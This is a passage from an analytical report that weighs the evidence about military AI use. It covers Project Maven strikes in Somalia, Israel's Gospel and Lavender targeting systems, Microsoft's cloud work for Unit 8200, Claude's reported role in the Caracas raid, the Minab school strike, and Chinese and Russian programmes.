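| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | Up by about a third |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | Up by at least 40% |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths and the higher rate for the other 19.

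The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With counts this small, the difference could easily be chance. The figures are also minimums, and they depend on local reports of strikes in places few investigators can reach.

The larger problem is that other things changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama's "near certainty" rules for strikes there. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

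The rules were loosened about nine months before Maven, so the period before it includes both strict and loose rules, while the period after includes only loose ones. If looser rules led to more deaths, the comparison would show a rise even if Maven had no effect. Strikes were also increasing before the software arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, in an article archived under Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's total. Maven was present for only the last few weeks of that year.

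The date of Maven's arrival also does not show when it began to influence strikes, because the analysts at Baledogle disconnected the first version. Some of the strikes in the "after" period must have happened while nobody was using it.

Shabibi acknowledges much of this. His article lists the policy changes and says it is "nigh impossible" to gather enough cases to establish AI's role, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is literally accurate but suggests that AI caused the rise.

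Maven may well have contributed to the extra deaths. It was meant to find more targets faster, and more strikes would account for most of those deaths. But the figures would look the same if commanders with looser rules had ordered more strikes without Maven. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians", but Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

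A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months. Only the Pentagon could supply the necessary records, if it kept them. Official information about Somalia has also become scarcer. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

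## Unnamed insiders: Israeli targeting systems and the 2026 raid on Caracas

+972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call, published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of how their army chose targets in Gaza after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The journalists who interviewed the officers published no targeting files, and the officers remained anonymous, unlike Drew Cukor, who eventually put his name to his account of Project Maven. Readers can check the officers' accounts against one another and against what the Israeli military had already made public.

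### Gospel and the buildings

+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), software that combines large amounts of surveillance data and recommends buildings to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Each target file contained an estimate of how many civilians an attack would kill. If the standing order was "Collateral Damage 5", the army could strike any target with an estimate of five or fewer civilian deaths. A former officer said a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

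The Israeli military had been advertising software of this kind for years. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a 2020 article on the military's own website that described a tool closely resembling Gospel. The military promoted its May 2021 operation in Gaza as an "AI war", according to The Conversation. In 2023, before the October attack, former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi told the news site Ynet that a "machine" had produced 100 new targets a day during that operation, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza previously. On 2 November 2023, the military's spokesperson named Gospel and praised its speed.

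Gospel's existence and purpose were therefore public before the seven sources spoke. The sources added details the publicity had left out, such as the targeting of junior militants' homes and the pressure on staff. One said his unit was "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate".

The military said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in May 2021. Gospel may explain part of the increase, but a looser definition of a target would have lengthened the list even without new software. A former official said the army had not regularly marked junior members' homes for bombing in earlier operations.

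### How Lavender scored people

Gospel proposed buildings as targets, and a second system, Lavender, proposed people. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war described Lavender in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024).

Developers gave the software data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it learned which characteristics those members shared. It then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 based on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

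The article's examples of incriminating characteristics, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months, come from a 2021 book on military AI. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, published it under a pen name. The book does not mention Lavender, so the characteristics Lavender used remain unknown.

Human Rights Watch believes Lavender used "positive-unlabelled learning". Software of this kind starts with people whom the army has identified as militants and a much larger group whose status is unknown. The larger group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, and the software looks for members who resemble the known militants. The NSA's SKYNET experiment had a similar design. The results depend heavily on who is in the first group. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said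 they had included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry in it. Software trained on data about such people will tend to flag others who live and communicate as they do.

Once Lavender had marked someone, an officer checked that the voice on the phone was a man's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when the target entered his family's home. If the expected number of civilian deaths was within the current limit, the air force could bomb the house. According to B., a senior officer, by then the phone often belonged to a son, a brother or a stranger.

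### The figures

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. B. described this number as a peak and said the total depended on the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. No source said how many of the marked people the army attacked.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly marked.

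This error rate is the share of people on the list who were wrongly included, so it cannot be compared directly with SKYNET's false alarm rates, which are shares of all the innocent people screened. The 3,700 people wrongly listed would be about 0.16 per cent of Gaza's civilians, almost the same as the 0.18 per cent false alarm rate of one SKYNET model. Lavender's list was reportedly nine-tenths correct, while that SKYNET model's list would have been nearly all mistakes, because militants were far more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza.

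A sample of several hundred is large enough that chance is a minor concern. What the checkers counted as affiliation matters more, because the article refers to Hamas in one place and to its military wing in another. The rate would also have worsened whenever officers lowered the threshold.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that pace, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

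The next table shows how many people stood behind each claim and what other evidence supports it.

| Claim | Sources | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel recommends buildings to attack | Seven for the article as a whole | Military statement, November 2023 |
| Lavender scores people by their resemblance to known militants | Six for the article as a whole | Lecture by a Unit 8200 officer, February 2023 |
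| Software signals when a target is at home | Several | Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses such a tool |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four | None |
| 90 per cent of a sample were correct | Number not given | None |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each target | One | None |
| The army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant | Two, one for each figure | Later reporting by the New York Times |

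The best corroboration is the lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Colonel Yoav". He described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that was trained on lists of known militants and rated other people by their similarity to them, with officers setting the threshold. He said the army had first used it in May 2021. Human Rights Watch concluded that the tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. Yoav also insisted that people of "flesh and blood" made the decisions.

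In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The report, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, supports the higher of the two limits but does not link the order to Lavender.

Much of the other coverage adds no independent support. +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian before publication (Fortune, 2024), and outlets such as Ynetnews repeated the same officers' 90 per cent figure.

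The sources also disagreed about timing. E., an intelligence officer, said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it was ending just as the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists, and the lists caused far fewer deaths than the article suggests. Another source said that everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking software a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion. The published accounts do not show which source was right.

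Two remarks make the officers more credible. One officer admitted adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed. B. defended the software, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. People who had agreed on a story to discredit the army would probably have left out both remarks.

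### The Israeli military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the central claims. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. The Washington Times (2024) quoted a spokesman who denied that the army had automatically approved any strike expected to kill 15 to 20 civilians.

The fullest defence is a statement that the IDF (2024) published in June of that year and updated in October 2026. It says that binding procedures require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. A third person, an operational commander, then decides whether to strike after assessing the military advantage and expected civilian harm of that particular attack. The IDF says that Gospel can only suggest objects for an analyst to investigate, and that a name in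 Lavender cannot be the sole basis for treating someone as a target. It argues that analysts need help with the volume of data because Hamas has tens of thousands of fighters and hides among civilians, and that better-organised data leads to fewer mistakes.

Parts of this are persuasive. The six officers themselves agreed that Hamas operated from civilian areas. An analyst with all the relevant records on one screen may well make fewer errors than one who has to search for them. An intelligence officer also sees only part of a long process, and a commander or lawyer may have made checks he didn't know about.

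But most of the statement describes the army's rules rather than the practice the officers reported. Even if the rules require an independent examination of every target, staff under pressure to produce more targets can still listen to a voice for 20 seconds and move on.

The military's own record favours the officers on one point where the two sides directly contradict each other. The military told the Guardian that it used no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", but Colonel Yoav had described such a system fourteen months earlier. The later claim that the tools cannot "generate targets on their own" also fits poorly with Kochavi's boast about 100 targets a day.

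RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that nobody could fully judge the claims about the systems without access to them. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used them. It did find data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and appeared to come from systems for tracking evacuation and estimating civilian harm. The population figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census.

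### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Their investigation drew on leaked Microsoft files as well as interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli intelligence. The system had been running since 2022, and its users had a slogan, "a million calls an hour".

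According to the files, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, which the Guardian equated to about 200 million hours of audio. That is 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of uncompressed telephone sound, so the number of hours seems to have been calculated from storage space rather than by counting recordings. Sources from Unit 8200 also said that officers used the calls to prepare air strikes, a claim that rested on their word.

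In May 2025, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it said it had no information about the kind of data the unit stored, and it commissioned another review. The Israeli military said Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and had not in the past.

On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry but kept its other contracts, including those for cybersecurity. Smith's statement is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

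Microsoft's reviewers read the company's own business records and did not look at the customer's data. They could confirm that the ministry was using the storage, but not what the recordings contained or whether anyone had used them to choose a target.

### Claude and the raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed several sites in Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. On 13 February the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation. According to the text carried by To Vima (2026), its sources were "people familiar with the matter", who said the military had access to Claude through Palantir. The Pentagon declined to comment. Anthropic said it could not discuss whether Claude was used in any particular operation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

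Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources who said the military had used Claude during the raid itself as well as in the preparations. Axios could not establish what Claude had done. The military had previously used it to analyse satellite images and intelligence.

*Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid but "played no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. The article supports this with what people at Palantir said about their products in general, in which language models usually make up 10 to 20 per cent of an application. This is weak evidence about Claude's role in the Caracas raid.

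Nobody has officially confirmed that the military used Claude in the raid, or that its output influenced a decision. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, came closest of any named official when he recalled worrying that the software might fail or refuse a task in "the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). His remark suggests that Claude was used in the raid, but he did not say so.

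It is also unclear whether the military broke Anthropic's rules, which prohibit using Claude to facilitate violence. A source told Axios the company was confident that the military had complied with its policy in all cases. Using Claude to summarise intelligence reports might be allowed, while using it to choose a building to bomb would not be, so the answer depends on what the military used Claude for, which no source specified.

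### The conversation with Palantir

The dispute that followed was partly about a conversation between Anthropic and Palantir after the raid. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software to capture Maduro, which implied that it might disapprove. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask. Albergotti reported that the companies had discussed the subject at a regular meeting, and that the Palantir executive "gathered" that Anthropic disapproved and told the Pentagon.

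In a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic denied having raised concerns with any partner "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out a question at a regular meeting, which might be simple curiosity, whereas an unprompted call would suggest alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated the denial to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 24 February, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

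Several officials, including Michael, gave the Pentagon's version, but none of them is known to have been present. Their accounts all appear to come from one Palantir executive's impression, so they amount to a single source. Both companies may remember the same words but disagree about what those words implied.

The larger disagreement was over the terms of use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for all lawful purposes. When talks failed at the end of February, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

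According to AIChief, Sarah Heck of Anthropic stated in a declaration filed in the lawsuits that no employee had asked for a right to approve military operations. She added that during the negotiations the Pentagon had never mentioned its fear that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. According to Breaking Defense (2026), she wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were a pretext for unlawful retaliation. Her order (Lin, 2026) left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. In August the court ruled for Anthropic again, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.

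The Pentagon had relied on a second designation with a different legal basis. An appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a security risk. Neither ruling depended on Claude's role in the Caracas raid.

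### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to an investigation that Bloomberg published in September.

Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an unreleased internal Pentagon review. They blamed the strike on flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The cuts had severely weakened the office responsible for protecting civilians. The military had also relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes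 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Erfan's headline goes further than these officials, who listed AI as one cause among several. If the information about the site was out of date, a human analyst working from the same file could have made the same recommendation. But an analyst with several hours might have looked for a newer image and noticed the school. The officials' account therefore suggests that the missing check mattered at least as much as the software.

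David Petraeus, a retired general who did not take part in the strike, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because a commander can approve a recommendation without knowing that it rests on old data.

Bloomberg's sources were better placed because they had worked on the review. But they were reporting investigators' conclusions, not what they had seen in the operations room, and officials may find it easier to blame software and budget cuts than a named commander. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). These changes fit the claim that the intelligence was outdated and suggest that commanders do not regard AI as the main problem. As of September,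 the military had not officially accepted responsibility for the strike.

### What testimony can establish without documents

Unnamed witnesses are most reliable about their own work. When B. says that he checked a target in 20 seconds, he is describing something he did dozens of times a day, so unless he is lying, at least one senior officer worked that way. Showing that the whole army did would take witnesses from several operations rooms, and +972 could not say where its sources had served without helping the army to identify them.

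Totals and rates are less reliable. An officer might have read the figure of 37,000 on a screen or heard it in a briefing, and if the briefing was wrong, four officers who attended it would all repeat the mistake. Only the written results of the accuracy test could show what the 90 per cent meant.

Testimony is weakest on motives and causes. A Palantir executive could report what someone from Anthropic asked, but could only infer disapproval. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg could say that Maven recommended the school as a target, but to show that the recommendation caused the strike, they would need to know what commanders would have done without it.

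A denial is poor evidence against a witness unless it is specific, and it deserves more weight if it could be proved false. The Israeli military specifically denied that Microsoft stored its data, and Microsoft's own records undermined that claim within two months. Under pressure from its employees and the press, Microsoft was willing to have outside lawyers examine those records. The Israeli military has not opened Lavender's logs to anyone comparable, and the Pentagon has kept its Minab review private.

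## What is known of Chinese and Russian programmes

Between 2019 and 2022, journalists and researchers outside China published six caches of internal files from Xinjiang, the north-western region where the authorities have detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities. Files can therefore leak even where the state controls the press, although all six caches needed foreign publishers. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) traces three of the caches to anonymous people in Xinjiang, one to social media groups that local officials used, and one to a hacker. The remaining cache, a police database from the regional capital, came from a source who may have leaked or hacked it.

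Nothing comparable has emerged about how the Chinese military uses AI. Most of the public evidence comes from purchasing notices that the military itself put online.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) gathers data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for officials to investigate. Its supplier belongs to CETC, a state-owned military contractor. CETC announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for software to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour, but the criteria were not public at the time.

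Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) revealed details of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police surveillance system in Xinjiang. The organisation had obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform, and it hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse-engineer the app.

Officials use the app to record residents' details, down to car colour and height in centimetres, under their national identity numbers. The platform adds the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles, as well as electricity use and data from petrol stations. It flags behaviour it treats as abnormal, such as using a phone registered to someone else, consuming too much electricity or leaving the home district without police permission. It sends these cases to officials through the app, and they investigate and report back. Officials then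 consider the people on the resulting lists for detention.

A relative's new phone number or foreign contacts can also prompt an investigation. The app flags 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious, along with habits such as "often avoiding using the front door". It also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, which gives them a reason to pursue every flag.

An interviewer for The Diplomat (2019) described the platform as using AI, but the criteria in the app look more like fixed rules. Human Rights Watch did not log in or connect to the central servers, which may run more sophisticated software. There is no published error rate comparable to SKYNET's, and one would be hard to define because the platform flags lawful behaviour that the authorities consider suspicious. Flagging a person who really did use WhatsApp, for example, would count as a correct result.

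The app is almost certainly genuine. Its digital certificate matched that of another app from the same developer, and a person familiar with the app recognised its screens. The heads of CETC and the developer did not answer a letter from Human Rights Watch.

The China Cables, which the journalists' consortium ICIJ published in November 2019, reveal some of what happened to the people the platform flagged, which the app could not show. They include a secret telegram on how to run the camps and four bulletins about the platform, all from 2017. One bulletin records that the platform had flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and that in a single week in June officials there sent 15,683 of them, nearly two in three, to "education and training", the official term for the camps.

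An anonymous source in Xinjiang supplied the files, which reached ICIJ through exiled Uyghurs. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, said the files "adhere 100%" to the templates he had seen, according to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019). ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents* adds that two people recognised the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, though a skilled forger could imitate both the templates and the signature. Former detainees also corroborated the contents, but they were better placed to confirm conditions in the camps than the platform's weekly totals.

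The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". In the same statement it defended Xinjiang's "vocational education and training centres", so it disputed the facilities' purpose but not their existence.

The Police Files of 2022 came from a hacker who broke into the computers of two county police forces and gave tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a German researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an advocacy group in Washington. Spreadsheets covering nearly the whole population of one county, about 286,000 people, indicate that more than 12 per cent of its adults from ethnic minorities were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2018. That figure includes everyone in custody, whether or not the platform had flagged them, so it does not show how many people were detained because of the software.

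Zenz checked the files against one another and against earlier leaks, and examined the identity numbers and camera data attached to more than 5,000 photographs of people whom the police had taken in. He acknowledged that these comparisons might not catch forgeries based on published documents, which someone could produce to discredit research on Xinjiang. So many photographs would be much harder to fake. Teams from 13 media organisations also made their own checks. Individual documents are less certain. Zenz wrote in ChinaFile that public information could not fully corroborate one classified speech, although a local government website had published a summary containing the same key phrases. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the files as "cobbled-together material", DW reported.

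Another such leak may be harder. Zenz writes that in October 2019 the regional authorities ordered local offices to move their files to secured databases and offline systems, and to remove evidence of who was in detention.

### i-Soon and other contractors

In February 2024 someone posted hundreds of pages of contracts, product manuals and staff lists from i-Soon, a private company that sold hacking services to the Chinese police. The company's website had already listed the Ministry of Public Security as a client, but the files revealed what the police could buy and the prices, including $55,000 for hacking Vietnam's economy ministry.

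*Leaked hacking files show Chinese spying on citizens and foreigners alike* (Bajak and Kang, 2024) reported that two i-Soon employees had confirmed the leak and said the police were investigating it. China's Foreign Ministry did not immediately comment. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* provided further support by linking the company to three hacking groups that security researchers already knew. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers.

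Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. John Hultquist, an analyst at Google's security company Mandiant, suggested it could be a rival intelligence service, an unhappy employee or a competitor. The leaker's motive may have affected which files were released. The files showed no successful attack on a NATO country, and Dakota Cary, another analyst, pointed out that a leaker inside China would have had good reason to leave such material out.

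Some of i-Soon's products automated tedious work, such as analysing the contents of email accounts, but analysts found no especially novel tools. In a draft contract, i-Soon offered to help Xinjiang's police track Uyghurs abroad using hacked airline and phone records. The contract may never have been signed, and as a sales document it may exaggerate what the company could do.

Files later leaked from Geedge Networks showed that the company had supplied surveillance and censorship tools to Xinjiang and to four foreign countries, including Myanmar and Pakistan, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. The Record described leaked source code and training material for "Expedition Cloud", a platform for practising attacks on replicas of neighbouring countries' networks. Such material is rare evidence of preparation, since outsiders usually learn of these attacks only from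 the traces they leave. It does not show which attacks, if any, followed.

### What the Chinese military advertises for

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes requests for much of the equipment and software it wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. The researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used a language model to translate the requests and then read a large subset themselves.

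They found the PLA "strikingly explicit" about what it wanted. In one notice, it asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it asked for software to recognise submarines from sonar data, to predict social unrest from news and social media, or to replace faces in videos. Another notice was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, the early steps of the kill chain.

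The sample is skewed because the PLA aimed these notices especially at companies that had not worked with it before, and most offered small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suit experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, but this may mean only that the PLA orders those in secret from its established suppliers. Some wording is also hard to translate, since the Chinese term for "target detection" can refer to ordinary object recognition. The researchers kept some doubtful notices about space in their analysis.

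An award shows that a supplier agreed to provide what a unit requested, but not that the product worked. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which 1,222, or 78 per cent, won only one. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties were still the leading suppliers.

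More recent notices concern large language models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of notices from the previous six months for tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of them and that neither DeepSeek nor China's defence ministry replied to Reuters' questions. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick described a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. They also found a military laboratory's request for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American law bars from export to China.

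Costello (2026), writing for the data company WireScreen, used more than 3,800 military and government records to trace purchases of restricted Nvidia chips through a network of 374 companies and institutions. His findings and those of McFaul and Bresnick are relevant to a dispute in Washington over export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. The notices show that some PLA units want the chips anyway, but McFaul and Bresnick, who favour tighter controls, concede that they cannot tell how widely the PLA uses them.

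Academic papers and patents are another public source. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 and found that Chinese military researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The newest report, published by two committees of the US House of Representatives in November 2026, combined procurement records with evidence of people's movements. According to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, a leading AI developer, most recently in August, but what they discussed is unknown.

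These records have become harder to access. In 2023 China cut off foreign access to many contracts, patents, dissertations and statistics, CSET researchers wrote in Time. The Wall Street Journal reported that American think tanks, including CSET, had helped prompt the restrictions by using such data. The notices behind *Wish List* are no longer online, and the study withholds references to individual documents because of their sensitivity. Readers therefore have to trust the researchers, much as they would a journalist with an anonymous source, even though the PLA originally published the notices openly.

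In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested whether all 13,508 official Chinese government websites could be reached from 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad, but only about 10 per cent showed clear signs of deliberate blocking. Brussee attributed most of the other failures to poor network connections. Relevant documents were still available in 2026, when McFaul and Bresnick were finding requests for American chips.

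Chinese officials have a coherent reason for blocking. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, warned that combining separate pieces of published information could reveal state secrets. American classification rules also take this risk into account.

### Vulkan and Alabuga

The two best-known leaks about Russian military technology came from people who opposed the invasion of Ukraine. Days after the invasion began in February 2022, an anonymous source approached the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung with files from NTC Vulkan, a Moscow software contractor. In March 2023 a group of news organisations, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, published the Vulkan Files, which drew on more than 5,000 pages of emails, plans and contracts dated 2016 to 2021.

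The files describe three main projects for Russia's military and security services. Scan-V would search the internet for weaknesses in foreign computer systems and store them for later attacks. Amezit would control internet traffic in a given region and run large numbers of fake social media accounts. Krystal-2V would train staff to disrupt railways and other infrastructure. Scan-V and Amezit would automate reconnaissance and propaganda work that otherwise takes many people. But nothing published from the files shows software choosing and attacking a target by itself.

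Officials from five Western intelligence agencies and independent security experts told the journalists that the files appeared authentic. The experts' agreement is useful because most of those agencies serve governments that oppose Russia in the war. Neither Vulkan nor the Kremlin answered the reporters' questions. The documents record tests and payments, so Vulkan probably built at least part of what it promised, but the experts found no conclusive evidence that Russia had used the systems in a particular attack.

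The second leak concerned a drone factory in the Alabuga industrial zone, about 900 kilometres east of Moscow. In August 2023 the Washington Post published details from internal documents supplied by a person involved in the work. The documents set out a plan to build 6,000 drones of Iran's Shahed-136 design by the summer of 2025, first by assembling Iranian parts and later by making the whole aircraft in Russia. Staff used code words, calling the drones "boats".

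The White House had released a satellite image of the factory that June, before the leak. Specialists at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, also studied the documents and considered them credible. Russia initially denied using foreign drones: the Kremlin's spokesman said in October 2022 that its forces used Russian equipment with Russian names. In July 2025 the defence ministry's television channel, Zvezda, broadcast a film from inside the factory, in which the factory's director said that output was nine times what was originally planned. He may have been exaggerating, but if he was even roughly right, the leaked target was out of date within two years.

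The documents are mostly about manufacturing. The basic drone flies to coordinates that its operators enter before launch, so it is not an autonomous weapon. According to the Post, engineers at Alabuga were exploring swarm attacks in which drones would coordinate a strike among themselves. That was an ambition in 2023. The electronics in captured drones are better evidence of what later models can do.

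### Secrecy or attention?

The public knows much more about American military AI than about Chinese or Russian systems. The table compares what is publicly known about two Chinese cases and Project Maven, using the five facts that a government can hide.

| Fact | Xinjiang platform | Chinese military AI | Project Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists | Contractor's announcement | The PLA's notices | Official memo |
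| Who builds it | Procurement notices | Award notices | Google employees |
| Forces are using it | Leaked bulletins | Scattered indications | Official statements |
| How it works | Analysis of the app | Specifications in requests | Officials and insiders |
| How well it performs | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed accuracy figures |

The imbalance is partly due to where people look. Anyone who read Chinese and knew where to find the PLA's notices could read them, but most of what the public knows about them comes from a few research groups. Zenz published or analysed five of the six Xinjiang caches, and a field that relies so heavily on one person has probably missed things. Exiled Uyghurs had a strong motive to bring out files about the camps. Washington's debate over export controls has drawn attention to American chips in Chinese hands, so a Chinese targeting system that used only domestic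 chips would attract less interest.

Purchasing notices do not include test results or strike records, so having more people read them would not fill that gap. No Chinese or Russian court or legislature has forced the armed forces to release these records. In the United States, a leak often led to an official confirmation, a lawsuit, a hearing or a memoir that added to what was known. The Chinese and Russian governments have usually responded with denial or silence, so the information in a leaked file remains incomplete.

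The files that leaked came from places where many people had access to them. Township officials in Xinjiang shared spreadsheets on a commercial messaging service, and i-Soon and Vulkan were private companies with ordinary staff. A military targeting system probably has far fewer users, who face severe punishment if they talk. An officer willing to take that risk might also go to a foreign intelligence service, which would have strong reasons to keep the material secret.

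Little is known about China's systems partly because the country has not fought a major war since 1979. Much of the evidence about American and Israeli systems began with strikes that left survivors and wreckage, and that soldiers involved later regretted. No such evidence has emerged about the PLA's targeting software, some of which may never have gone beyond trials. Russia is at war, and its captured drones have revealed details about its weapons that leaked files have not.

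Secrecy therefore probably explains most of the gaps in what is known about how Chinese and Russian systems perform. Much of the missing information about what the two militaries are buying is probably missing because few researchers have looked for it. That information is easier to find for China than for Russia. Brussee notes that Russia has blocked foreign access to many of its government websites since 2022, and there is no published study of Russian military purchases on the scale of CSET's.

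## Official statements, court-ordered releases and recovered weapons

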